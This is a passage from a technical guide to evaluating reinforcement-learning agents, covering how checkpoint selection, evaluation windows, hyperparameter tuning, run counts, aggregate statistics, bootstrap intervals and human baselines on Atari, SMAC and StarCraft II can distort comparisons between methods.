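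Castro cites a 2024 study in which the ranking of Atari agents depended heavily on the length of the experiment, and argues that the research question should determine the length. Atari 100k suits a claim about learning quickly, and 200 million frames suits a claim about how well an agent eventually plays. BBF's developers also trained their agent, which is strong on Atari 100k, for longer to make sure that it had not simply been fitted to the short training run.

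### Four scores from one run

Machado and colleagues discuss four ways to reduce a training run to one number:

- the average over the last episodes of training, often the last 100;
- the average over separate test episodes after training, with learning switched off;
- the score of the best checkpoint, found by testing the agent at intervals;
- the area under the learning curve, which amounts to the average score over the whole run.

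Suppose three agents train on the same game. Agent C reaches 500 points early in training but finishes at 100. Agent D improves steadily to 300. Agent E presses buttons almost at random throughout training to explore the game and averages 20 points, but it scores 400 when the researcher turns off the random moves.

| Reported score | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 training episodes | 100 | **300** | 20 |
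| Test after training | 100 | 300 | **400** |
| Best checkpoint | **500** | 300 | 400 |
| Average over the whole run | **265** | 197 | 20 |

Each agent wins under at least one rule. In the game Centipede, Machado and colleagues found a real agent that behaved like agent C. Blob-PROST scored highly early in training and then lost its good policy. DQN's best score was much lower, but it was more stable. Reporting either the best checkpoint or the area under the curve makes Blob-PROST look much better than DQN.

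Machado and colleagues recommend reporting scores from the last training episodes, because they think a learning agent should keep improving with experience and should play well while it learns. This rule puts agent E at a disadvantage, and whether that is fair depends on how the agent will be used. Mistakes during training matter if the agent will learn on the job, but if it trains in a simulator and only the finished policy matters, a test after training is the right measure. The report should then include the rate of random actions during the test, since Atari agents tend to score better with a few random actions than with none, and many researchers therefore keep some.

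The area under the curve rewards fast learning, but it cannot distinguish steady progress from an erratic run with the same average.

### Why the best checkpoint scores too high

Researchers who save copies of an agent during training have good reason to keep the best one, but the copy with the highest test score got that score by being good, lucky or both.

If two checkpoints each have a true average of 100 points, and each test gives 90 or 110 with equal probability, there are four equally likely pairs of results: 90 and 90, 90 and 110, 110 and 90, and 110 and 110. The higher score is 90 in one case and 110 in the other three, so the "best checkpoint" scores 105 on average, with the extra five points due entirely to luck.

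If the researcher now tests the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes, the result is 90 or 110 with equal probability, so the average is 100. The second test removes the bias because luck in the first test doesn't affect it. Machado and colleagues recommend retesting for anyone who reports a best score.

The bias grows with the number of checkpoints. The next table assumes that every checkpoint has a true average of 100 and that the tests are independent, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 10 points.

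| Checkpoints tested | Average score of the best one | Average on a second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 112 | 100 |
| 20 | 119 | 100 |
| 50 | 122 | 100 |

A run of 200 million frames has 50 tests on DQN's schedule of one every 4 million. The bias from reporting the best test score also favours erratic agents. With 20 checkpoints, it adds about 19 points to the score of an agent whose tests have a standard error of 10 and about 9 points to that of an agent with a standard error of 5, so the erratic agent appears to lead by about 9 points when the two are equally good.

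This kind of mismatch has reversed a published ranking. On Atari 100k, CURL's published score was higher than that of DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to small budgets. But CURL's score came from a protocol that takes a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) scored DER with CURL's protocol, and it did far better than CURL's published result. Their experiments strongly support DER as the better agent.

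Small tests make the problem worse. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, a checkpoint's peak score of 66.7% on a 36-item test fell to 55.6% in a later evaluation. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way with 36 items, and 4.4 with 500.

A run's best score can exceed its final score partly through luck and partly because the policy got worse. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, compares each run's best checkpoint out of about 20 with the average of its last five. The best was higher by 5.5 percentage points on average for one method and by 13.6 for another. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at all 20 checkpoints, and each were tested on 100 independent episodes, luck alone would raise the best score by about 9 points. Luck probably added less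 in the benchmark, because every checkpoint was tested on the same 100 seeds, so some of the errors were shared. Some runs did get worse. On the task of closing a dishwasher, one method's runs peaked at 97.0% on average and finished at 27.2%. The benchmark's main table uses the last five checkpoints because that choice does not depend on the results.

Another solution is to choose the checkpoint on different tasks from those in the final test. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains command-line agents, picks each method's checkpoint by its success rate on a set of validation tasks and uses the benchmark only for the final score. This includes the baselines, so one that gets worse late in training can still be scored on an earlier checkpoint. This keeps lucky checkpoint choices from inflating the benchmark score, but readers still need the learning curves to see that a baseline was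 unstable.

Researchers can also check whether the rule for choosing a score affects their conclusions. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) scored the same 24 language-model training runs at a single best checkpoint for each run, at a separate best checkpoint for each test, and at a fixed training budget. Reporting peak scores instead of scores at the fixed budget raised the baselines by 1.98 points on average and the new methods by 1.71. The main leads held under every rule, but several leads of less than a point reversed.

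### How long a stretch to average

Researchers who score the end of training still have to choose how much of training counts as the end. Zhang and colleagues compared ANO with older algorithms, including PPO and two variants called PAPO and SPO, on tasks that included the Atari games and six simulated robot tasks. In their main comparison they averaged scores over the last 2% of training, and they repeated the calculation with longer windows. The scores below are interquartile means, where 1 is human level on Atari and the level of a trained expert agent on the robot tasks.

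| Share of training averaged | Atari: ANO | Atari: PAPO | Robots: ANO | Robots: SPO | Robots: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2% | **0.935** | 0.929 | **0.930** | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Last 10% | 0.914 | **0.919** | **0.941** | 0.931 | 0.908 |
| Last 50% | **0.810** | 0.791 | 0.899 | **0.909** | 0.872 |
| All of it | **0.561** | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.517 | **0.565** |

In the paper's table, the ranking changes with the evaluation window. PAPO leads on Atari with a 10% window, while on the robot tasks SPO leads with a 50% window and PPO leads over the whole run. An appendix is therefore wrong to describe the ranking as "unchanged across evaluation windows", but the main text makes a weaker claim that is correct, that ANO comes first or second in every window.

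In the main results, ANO leads PAPO on Atari by 0.006 at the end of training, and Zhang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.11 for that lead. Averaged over all of training (last row), ANO leads by 0.072, with a probability above 99.9% that the lead is real. ANO therefore seems to learn faster than PAPO on Atari and finish at about the same level.

### SMAC's test schedule

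Under SMAC's rules, the researcher pauses training every 10,000 steps and runs 32 test battles with random exploration switched off, which gives a curve of win rate against training steps. The researcher does this for five runs with different seeds and plots the median win rate, along with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The paper should also state the number of runs and training steps.

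SMAC uses the median to limit the effect of outliers. If five runs finish at 90%, 88%, 85%, 0% and 0%, the median is 85% and the mean is 53%. The median describes a typical run but does not show that two of the five failed. The percentile range does show this, since its lower end is 0%, but a table that copies only the median leaves the failures out.

In a test of 32 battles, each battle is worth about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough for drawing a curve, where errors at neighbouring points tend to cancel out, but it is a poor basis for picking a maximum. A run of 2 million steps includes 200 tests, and if a team's true win rate were 70% throughout, its best single test would typically be 29 wins out of 32, or 91%.

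The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge counted a method as the best on a scenario only if its median win rate led by at least one battle in 32, or about 3 percentage points. That margin is thin, because one 32-battle test has a standard error of about 9 points for a team that wins half its battles, although smoothing the curves and taking the median of five runs reduces this error.

### Tuning on some games and testing on others

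Every learning algorithm has settings that its designers adjust by trial and error, such as the size of each update. Reporting the score from the best of several settings biases it upward, just as reporting the best of several checkpoints does. Tuning also fits the method to the games used, so a good score on those games may not carry over to others. ALE's creators therefore tuned on five games and tested on 50 others. Machado and colleagues note that later researchers sometimes tuned on the whole suite, and in some cases chose separate settings for each game.

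The ANO paper's full results show how much the choice of setting can matter. Zhang and colleagues tried three settings for each older method and up to six for ANO, then reported results for good settings on the same tasks they had used to choose them. On Atari, PPO scored between 0.757 and 0.887 depending on its setting, a spread more than 20 times as large as ANO's lead over PAPO. The next table shows what would have happened if they had chosen each method's setting on one group of tasks and tested it on the other.

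| Method | Atari, tuned on Atari | Atari, tuned on robots | Robots, tuned on robots | Robots, tuned on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANO | **0.935** | 0.825 | **0.930** | 0.876 |
| PAPO | 0.929 | **0.905** | 0.816 | 0.793 |
| SPO | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.925 | **0.925** |
| PPO | 0.887 | 0.816 | 0.919 | 0.913 |

ANO ranks first on both groups when researchers tune and test on the same tasks, and third on both when they tune and test on different ones. SPO keeps its scores because the same setting was best for it on both groups. Testing settings on a different kind of task is harsh, because Atari games have much less in common with simulated robots than with each other, and practitioners usually adjust settings for a new kind of problem. But the usual results table doesn't separate the algorithm's contribution to a lead from that of the settings.

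A poorly tuned baseline causes the opposite error. Castro writes that SimPLe, the method introduced with Atari 100k, appeared to beat Rainbow on that benchmark until other researchers tuned Rainbow for the small budget and found it significantly stronger. Castro also cites an experiment in which DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced only its optimiser, the routine that turns errors into changes to the network. The algorithms being compared therefore need similar tuning effort on the same tuning games. Castro advises keeping tuning and test games separate and comparing algorithms only on the test games.

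### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same game can get very different scores, because chance affects the network's starting weights, the actions the agent tries and the game itself. Most papers report between three and ten runs per game. To find out how misleading such results can be, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They drew small sets of runs at random, as if each set were one paper's results, and calculated each set's median score across games.

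The medians varied so much that a comparison based on a few runs could easily rank the wrong algorithm higher. Published medians rank the algorithm OTR above DER, but the larger experiment suggests that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that about 50 to 100 runs are needed, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believe are enough.

They also compared SPR, one of the five, with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. With medians, it took 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Even when they did not raise the copy's scores, two sets of 100 runs could differ by as much as 20%. On the 200-million-frame benchmark, five runs on each of 50 or more games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, which makes 50 runs per game impractical for most laboratories.

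The median across games is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent's true averages in three games are 100, 100 and 500, but its measured averages in the first two are equally likely to be 90 or 110. The median is then the higher of those two scores, which averages 105 instead of the true 100, as with the checkpoints. In the study, SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over the next algorithm.

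Publishing the seeds does not solve this. Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of results, because GPUs do not always perform the steps of a calculation in the same order. Even a perfectly repeatable run would only show the result for one seed, and readers want to know how the algorithm performs with others.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

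To summarise scores across many games, researchers first put them on a common scale, usually with random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. Suppose an agent plays four games, with two runs on each.

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| X | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Y | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Z | 200% | 1,000% | 600% |

The mean is 186%, although the agent is at or below human level in three of the four games. The median of the four averages is 65%. To get the interquartile mean, the researcher sorts all eight runs and discards the lowest two and the highest two. The remaining runs, 30%, 60%, 80% and 100%, average 67.5%.

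If the better run on game Z had reached 2,000%, the mean would have risen to 311%, while the median and interquartile mean would not have changed. If both runs on game W had scored zero, the median would still be 65%, and the interquartile mean would fall slightly, to 65%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because it resists outliers better than the mean and varies much less between sets of runs than the median.

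A single game can change which agent has the higher mean score on Atari 100k. In Burchi and Timofte's table, Δ-IRIS beats STORM on the mean (139% to 127%) but trails it on the median (53% to 58%). Δ-IRIS scored 302 in Breakout, more than ten times the human level, while STORM scored 16. Breakout contributes about 40 of the 139 percentage points in Δ-IRIS's mean, and without that game STORM would lead on the mean as well.

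The interquartile mean has a drawback: it does not rise when an agent improves only its worst quarter of runs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting two other measures with it. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of human level, counting runs above that level as zero. The probability of improvement is the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game. On Procgen, UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, the method it was reported to improve on.

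### Confidence intervals

Agarwal and colleagues want every summary score to come with an interval that shows how much it could change with new runs. The usual method is the stratified bootstrap. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies it to 56 Atari games with three runs each:

1. For each game, draw three runs at random from the three available, allowing repeats. This gives a new set of 168 runs.
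2. Calculate the summary score, such as the interquartile mean, for that set.
3. Repeat both steps 50,000 times.
4. Sort the 50,000 results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

"Stratified" means that the draws stay within each game, so every game keeps its three runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs are too narrow, and that the method works well with about ten or more. For a simple mean, the bootstrap understates the standard error by about 18% with three runs, 11% with five and 5% with ten.

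Applying such intervals to older results weakened several claims. On Atari with 200 million frames, the intervals for M-IQN and a version of Rainbow overlap heavily, although M-IQN's creators had claimed a better median. Overlap does not prove that two methods are equal, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between them. On six robot-control tasks, they found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on.

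### The choice of games

The bootstrap measures the uncertainty from a limited number of runs, but treats the set of games as fixed. Many papers use only part of the Atari suite to save computing time, and they choose different parts. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of games, using five seeds per game, the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals, the procedure Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Which agent scored higher depended on the subset. Careful statistical analyses of different subsets can therefore support opposite conclusions.

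Subsets chosen in advance to predict the full ranking, such as Atari-5, reduce this risk. So does committing to a complete standard list, such as the 26 games of Atari 100k, before seeing any results. A new subset that appears only in the paper proposing a method is suspect, because the researchers may have chosen it after seeing which games suited their method.

Castro, one of Agarwal's co-authors in 2021, now recommends relying less on aggregate scores and more on results for each game. A table covering 57 games and several methods is long, and per-game averages from five runs are noisy. But such a table can show that one method wins in games with small moving objects and loses in games with rare rewards, which is more useful to someone with a new problem than an overall rank. Agarwal and colleagues also published the scores of all their individual runs, so anyone can redo the comparison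 with a different list of games or a different summary.

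## Comparing with published scores of agents and humans

A new agent's score means little without another score to compare it with, usually an older agent's or a person's. Researchers can copy the older agent's score from its paper or retrain the agent themselves, but they nearly always use published human scores.

### Copying a score or running the agent again

Copying published scores takes no compute, while running one agent once on every Atari game takes about a GPU-year. A full study takes several GPU-years. Toromanoff and colleagues used more than four, and Nagarajan and colleagues, who compared several agents with five runs per game, estimated their total at between 8 and 13.

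A score copied from a paper is valid only for the settings that produced it, and the paper may not report a setting that affects the score, such as frame skip applied twice or Meta-World's replaced reward function. Researchers can match the settings by re-running the old method, but they may implement it badly or tune it less carefully than the new one.

Reproducing published results before changing the evaluation rules helps rule out bugs as the cause of a different score. Toromanoff and colleagues trained an existing open-source version of Rainbow on some games under the original conditions and checked that its results agreed with the published ones. When Rainbow later scored lower under the 2017 rules of Machado and colleagues, they had some reason to blame the rules rather than a bug. The check was incomplete because they afterwards rewrote the program and changed how it ranks new experience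 for learning.

In the re-run, Rainbow's median on the world-record scale fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, a drop nearly as large as its lead over DQN. The drop compares 30-minute scores, while the lead compares 5-minute scores, the only kind available for DQN under the same rules. The published figure uses the best checkpoint of each run, but the re-run uses the last 100 training episodes, so sticky actions, the full action set and the missing life signal may account for only part of the drop.

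A new agent trained under the 2017 rules would have to beat the re-run Rainbow by 61% to match the published score.

### Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

On Atari 100k, SimPLe, which learns a simulation of the game and practises inside it, beat Rainbow only while Rainbow kept its usual settings. With those settings, Rainbow updates its network once every four decisions, or at most 25,000 times in the whole test. *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) introduced a tuned version, DER, which updates after every decision and changes several other settings.

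The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, can do as much damage. In their main comparison on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every method. They then raised it to 0.001 to test how well each method performed at the higher rate.

| Method | Score at 0.0003 | Score at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ANO | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| SPO | 0.925 | 0.864 |
| PPO | 0.919 | 0.418 |

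ANO's lead over PPO grows from 0.01 to 0.50. This is a legitimate test of robustness, which is how Zhang and colleagues present it. But if a paper reported only the right-hand column as a test of performance, ANO would seem to have more than doubled PPO's score. Their claim that ANO at the higher rate still beats PPO at its "best-tuned" rate should also be read with caution, because the searches they list for PPO vary the limit on how far each update may move the policy but not the learning rate. The difference is also only 0.004, far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

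Unequal tuning can be hard to avoid when a new method doesn't work at first. Toromanoff and colleagues built Rainbow-IQN by adding a component to Rainbow, and found that it performed poorly with Rainbow's setting for how strongly the agent favours surprising experience. They tried four other values on five games and kept the best. They left Rainbow's settings close to the published ones, although its designers had chosen those for play without sticky actions or the full list of inputs. Rainbow-IQN's lead over Rainbow may therefore come partly from the search. However, the 14 games on which they ran both agents five times did not include the five tuning games.

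Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether an incidental setting explained their method's gain. Their method, Deep Double Q-learning (DDQL), trains two estimates of future reward where Double DQN trains one, and it updates its network half as often. The slower schedule alone could have produced the gain, so they also ran Double DQN with that schedule, three times on each of the 57 games, and it did no better than before. Most researchers could run this kind of control with little extra compute, giving the baseline any incidental setting that the new method changed.

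### When the reported and reproduced scores disagree

Even a careful re-run may not reproduce the published score, which leaves the researcher with two numbers for one method. Zhao and Chen (2026) reported both scores in *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis*, a paper on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without interacting with the environment. They re-ran five earlier methods, using one group of settings for each kind of task. The figures below are totals over nine robot-walking datasets, six maze datasets and three kitchen datasets, and the last row is the stronger version of their own method.

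| Method | Walking, reported | Walking, reproduced | Mazes, reported | Mazes, reproduced | Kitchen, reported | Kitchen, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 692.6 | 693.1 | 378.0 | 371.9 | 159.8 | 173.5 |
| IDQL | 739.2 | 738.7 | 474.9 | 481.1 | – | 197.4 |
| ACTIVE | 747.5 | 734.7 | 419.2 | 402.2 | 213.2 | 183.5 |
| PIQL | 738.9 | 544.1 | 500.0 | 88.4 | 209.5 | 107.1 |
| UNIQ | 766.5 | 699.7 | – | 151.5 | – | 146.3 |
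| IDQL-Agg (new) | | 741.3 | | 492.1 | | 202.0 |

The new method ranks first on all three kinds of task when compared with the reproduced scores, but on none when compared with the reported scores, where UNIQ and ACTIVE are ahead on walking, PIQL on mazes, and ACTIVE and PIQL on kitchen tasks.

Neither set of scores is conclusive. Some of the reported maze scores come from an older version of the data, and some of the papers tuned their settings separately for each dataset. Zhao and Chen could reproduce ACTIVE's reported results with such tuning, but they object that it picks settings by testing them in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. That is a good reason to use shared settings, but the ones they chose follow IQL and IDQL, the two methods whose totals held up. PIQL had no official code, so they wrote their own version and call it only an approximate reference.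 Its fall from 500 to 88 on the mazes is as likely to come from errors in that version as from a weakness in the method.

Matching totals can also hide differences on individual datasets. A re-run of IQL came within a point of its published walking total, but it scored 80.6 instead of the published 94.7 on a dataset in which a one-legged robot learns from mixed-quality recordings. Higher scores on other datasets offset the loss. Zhao and Chen report that adding their technique to IQL raises the walking total by 39.7 points, and 17.9 of those points come from that one dataset. Measured against the published IQL score, the gain there would be 3.8 points.

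Re-runs sometimes match or exceed published scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained each of five agents once, all of which learn a simulation of the game, and compared their Pong scores with the published ones.

| Agent | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 20.4 | 19.7 |
| TWISTER | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| Simulus | 19.9 | 20.8 |
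| STORM | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| DreamerV3 | −4.0 | −5.5 |

DIAMOND leads in the first column and Simulus in the second, while STORM gains 7.7 points and passes TWISTER. Lu and colleagues warn that the published scores may follow different protocols. They only wanted to check that their agents performed about as well as the originals before examining the simulations inside them. One run is enough for that but not for a ranking, because their error margins cover only how much one trained agent's score varies over 20 games.

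### What the human 100% stands for

To put an agent on the human scale, researchers calculate

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Toromanoff and colleagues list Breakout scores of 1.5 for random play, 30.5 for the usual human reference and 864 for the world record. Nagarajan and colleagues report an average of 234.2 for DDQL, so its human-normalised score is (234.2 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5) = 232.7 / 29, or 802%. Using the world record instead of the usual reference raises the divisor to 862.5 and lowers the score to 27%.

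| Breakout player | Points | Usual human = 100% | World record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Usual human reference | 30.5 | 100% | 3.4% |
| Double DQN | 163.4 | 558% | 18.8% |
| DDQL | 234.2 | 802% | 27.0% |
| World record | 864 | 2,974% | 100% |

The usual human reference score comes from the DQN team's 2015 paper. It is based on one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester had no special skill at these games, and Toromanoff and colleagues call the result a beginner's score.

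More than one list of these human scores is in use. The DQN paper gives 309.6 points for Enduro, while the list that Toromanoff and colleagues print and attribute to that paper gives 860.5. DDQL's Enduro score of 2,044 is 660% of the human score on the first list and 238% on the second, so a paper has to state which list it used.

The scale affects how much each game counts in an average, but not the order of agents within a game. In Double Dunk the human reference is only 1.74 points above random play, so each extra point adds 57 percentage points to an agent's score. In Video Pinball the reference is also barely above random, and DDQL's 360,293 points convert to about 17,700%.

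### World records and the word "superhuman"

Toromanoff and colleagues also put the human world records on the usual scale. The median record is about 4,400%, or 44 times as far above random play as the human tester's score. The mean is about 99,300%, but Video Pinball alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of it. Rainbow's published scores have a median of about 200%, which is commonly described as playing twice as well as a human, though the human in that comparison is the tester.

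Agents look much weaker when the human record, rather than the tester's score, is the 100% mark. Even Rainbow's original scores beat the record in only two games, and its re-run scores beat it in one. Both agents that Toromanoff and colleagues tested scored below 10% of the record in most games. These results are from 2019, and stronger agents followed. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester's score in all 57 standard games, but this is a much weaker result than beating the best human players in all of them.

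World records are also flawed baselines. A record is the best game anyone has registered, while an agent's score is an average over many episodes, so the comparison favours humans, just as choosing the best checkpoint favours an agent. Breakout's record is the highest score the game allows, so an agent can match it but not beat it. When Toromanoff and colleagues collected the records in July 2019, three of the 61 games had no registered record, and they had to estimate a few others, such as Enduro's, from the distance driven or the time played.

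A claim of "superhuman" performance should therefore specify which human the agent is compared with. For example, "DDQL averages 234 points in Breakout, against 30.5 for the 2015 tester and a record of 864" is still short and much more informative than "superhuman performance".

### Speed, sight and AlphaStar

Naming a strong opponent does not make a comparison fair if the agent has better controls. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays full games of StarCraft II rather than just the battles in SMAC, beat the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. DeepMind said the agent acted at about human speed. Korzekwa (2019) examined that claim for the research group AI Impacts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

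StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 and MaNa 270. Over their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 and MaNa 615. These peaks are not directly comparable, because MaNa reached his early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise commands to its army.

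Korzekwa therefore looked at combat separately, in 15 games between professionals and the five that AlphaStar won against MaNa. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 while fighting, and none was clearly above 450. One won a game with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's lowest combat peak in its five wins was just under 500, and it never misclicked. Korzekwa concluded that the speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match. The measurements depend on one person's judgement of when a player was fighting, but the gap is wide.

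AlphaStar also saw more of the map at once than a human player, who looks at one part at a time and spends actions moving the view. It received a list of units, with their positions and health, from every part of the map not hidden by the rules. For a later exhibition game, DeepMind trained a version that had to move its view, and MaNa beat it. The loss does not show how much the view mattered, because the new version had trained for only half as long and MaNa had found a tactic that it handled badly.

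DeepMind then let AlphaStar play on the public European ladder with a lower cap on its actions. In replays that players attributed to it, its action rate peaked at about 380, outside combat. It reached the top rank, which 200 players in the region hold, but Korzekwa did not think its rating made it the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

A cap on average speed would not have made the first matches fair, since AlphaStar's average was already below MaNa's, but it concentrated its actions in fights. Averages also count pointless commands. Korzekwa played one match against the game's built-in opponent normally, at 50 actions a minute, and another with many pointless commands, at 130, and did about equally well in both. A useful cap has to limit short bursts and be based on the speeds people reach in combat.

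Atari comparisons have the same gaps. With a frame skip of four, an agent makes 900 decisions a minute and can respond to an image within a fifteenth of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to react. Most tests also stop the agent after half an hour, while the record holder may have played all day. The agent's advantage in speed and the human's advantage in playing time may not cancel out.

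### An audit of two papers

Suppose a researcher wants to put DDQL and ANO in one Atari table. Each paper reports baselines run by its own group. The two papers' settings are as follows.

| Setting | DDQL | ANO |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 57 | 40, at least three of them outside the 57 |
| Frame skip | 4 | 4 |
| Sticky actions | 0.25 | Not stated; off by default in its software, EnvPool |
| Action set | All 18 | Not stated |
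| End of a training episode | Game over | Lost life |
| Training | 200 million frames | 24 million frames |
| Episode limit | 30 minutes | 30 minutes in Atlantis, 33 for TRPO, otherwise not stated |
| Reported score | Average of the last three test phases | Average over the last 2% of training |
| Runs per game | 5 | 5 |
| Baselines, all re-run | Double DQN | PPO, SPO, PAPO, TRPO |
| Scores for each game | Table | Learning curves |
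| Human reference scores | DQN Zoo, a DeepMind code collection | The DQN paper, and another paper for three games |

Methods from the same paper can share a table. DDQL and Double DQN ran under the same rules, so the finding that DDQL did better in 47 of 57 games needs no adjustment. ANO and the four methods it was compared with can also share a table, with a note about TRPO's separate limit.

Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. DDQL trained on more than eight times as many frames as ANO, without the life signal, and Nagarajan and colleagues tested it in separate episodes. Converting the results to human-normalised scores would not remove these differences, and the two papers may use different lists of human scores. DDQL's interquartile mean is 31% above Double DQN's and ANO's is 5% above PPO's, but these improvements aren't comparable either, because the baselines, training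 budgets and games all differ.

DDQL's closest published match is the Rainbow re-run by Toromanoff and colleagues. Both used sticky actions, all 18 actions, episodes that end at game over, a frame skip of four and 200 million frames, and both have scores for a 30-minute limit. In Defender, Rainbow scored 30,976 and DDQL 11,725. In Breakout, Rainbow scored 173 and DDQL 234. These scores could go in one table with a note that Rainbow's come from a single training run and from episodes played during training. Those differences could easily explain the Breakout gap, but the Defender gap is probably too large for them to explain.

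To rank DDQL against ANO, a researcher has to retrain both under one set of rules on the games they share, of which there are at most 37. With all 37 games and five runs per game, each method needs 185 runs. At the 2 to 3.5 GPU-days per run that Nagarajan and colleagues report, DDQL alone would take 370 to 650 GPU-days at 200 million frames, or about 45 to 80 at 24 million if training time is proportional to the number of frames.

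Using the shorter run without retuning DDQL would repeat the mistake made with Rainbow on Atari 100k. DDQL gradually reduces its random moves over its first million decisions, which make up 2% of a full run but 17% of a short one. The researcher would need to retune DDQL for the shorter run, or retune ANO if both ran for the longer one.

A researcher with a new method has an easier job, because they can adopt DDQL's settings and scoring rule exactly and copy the published Double DQN scores after a spot check. Training Double DQN five times on each of the five Atari-5 games would take 50 to 88 GPU-days, less than a tenth of the time for all 57 games. If the results match the published ones to within the usual variation between runs, the other 52 scores are probably safe to copy. If they don't, the researcher has found a difference in the settings or code before it affects the reported results.

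The ANO paper has no table of scores for each game and does not state its sticky-action setting or action set, so its baseline results cannot be reused for per-game comparisons. The released code may supply the missing settings, but anyone who wants PPO as a baseline for individual games will have to train it.

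## Changing the difficulty or the game on purpose

Two agents' scores are comparable only if the environment is the same for both. But researchers sometimes test one trained agent in two environments to find out what it has learned. An agent that guides the chicken across the road 31 times in Freeway may have learned to watch for cars, or only how to get through one particular pattern of traffic, and researchers can't tell which from its score in the ordinary game. If they change the traffic, an agent that watches for cars should still do fairly well, and one that learned only the original pattern should not.

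*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which Aggarwal and Welleck ran models on 100 generated minigames, once in real time and once with the game paused while the model was thinking. GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of them in real time and 75.0% with the pauses. Only the timing differed, so the gap measures how much the model's speed held it back.

### Modes, difficulties and flavours

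The Atari 2600 had difficulty switches and a select button that chose among several versions, or modes, of a game. ALE left both at their defaults until version 0.6, released in December 2017. In *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare pointed out that agents had been playing the easiest levels of the 60 available games. ALE offers only the single-player modes and calls each combination of mode and difficulty a flavour.

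The number of flavours varies a great deal, according to Farama Foundation's current list:

| Game | Modes | Difficulties | Flavours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Breakout | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Freeway | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Pong | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hero | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Asterix, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge | 1 | 1 | 1 each |

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, counted only 48 Atari games with more than one flavour, so a study of flavours cannot cover the whole suite. Those games have 414 flavours in total, an average of fewer than nine per game.

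Some flavours change a game only slightly, while others change its rules. In Freeway, the modes alter the number, type and speed of the vehicles, and on the harder difficulty a chicken struck by a vehicle returns to the start instead of moving back one lane. In Space Invaders, the harder setting widens the player's cannon, so it is easier to hit, and some modes have moving shields or invisible invaders. The later Breakout modes hide the bricks except for a brief flash when the ball hits one. An agent that sees only its last four images, about a quarter of a second of play, cannot remember which bricks are left.

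A mode can also change which joystick inputs have an effect, and therefore the minimal action set. A typical Atari network has one output for each action, so a network trained with six actions has no output for a seventh, which can make a test impossible to run. If two flavours have minimal action sets of the same size but with different actions, the network's third output may select "left" in one and "fire" in the other. Giving the agent all 18 inputs in both flavours avoids these problems.

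Switching to a new mode can be at least as large a change as switching to a new game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes that a mode can alter the rules substantially, while two different games may have similar controls and goals.

### One agent, several flavours

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default flavour of four games, then tested the agents in other flavours without further training (a zero-shot test). They also trained new DQN agents from scratch in each of those other flavours for 50 million frames. Each figure below is an average over five runs with sticky actions on.

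| Game and change | Trained and tested on the default | Trained on the default, tested on the variant | Trained and tested on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars vary their speed (mode 4) | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, buses and more, faster traffic (mode 1) | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields (mode 1) | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |
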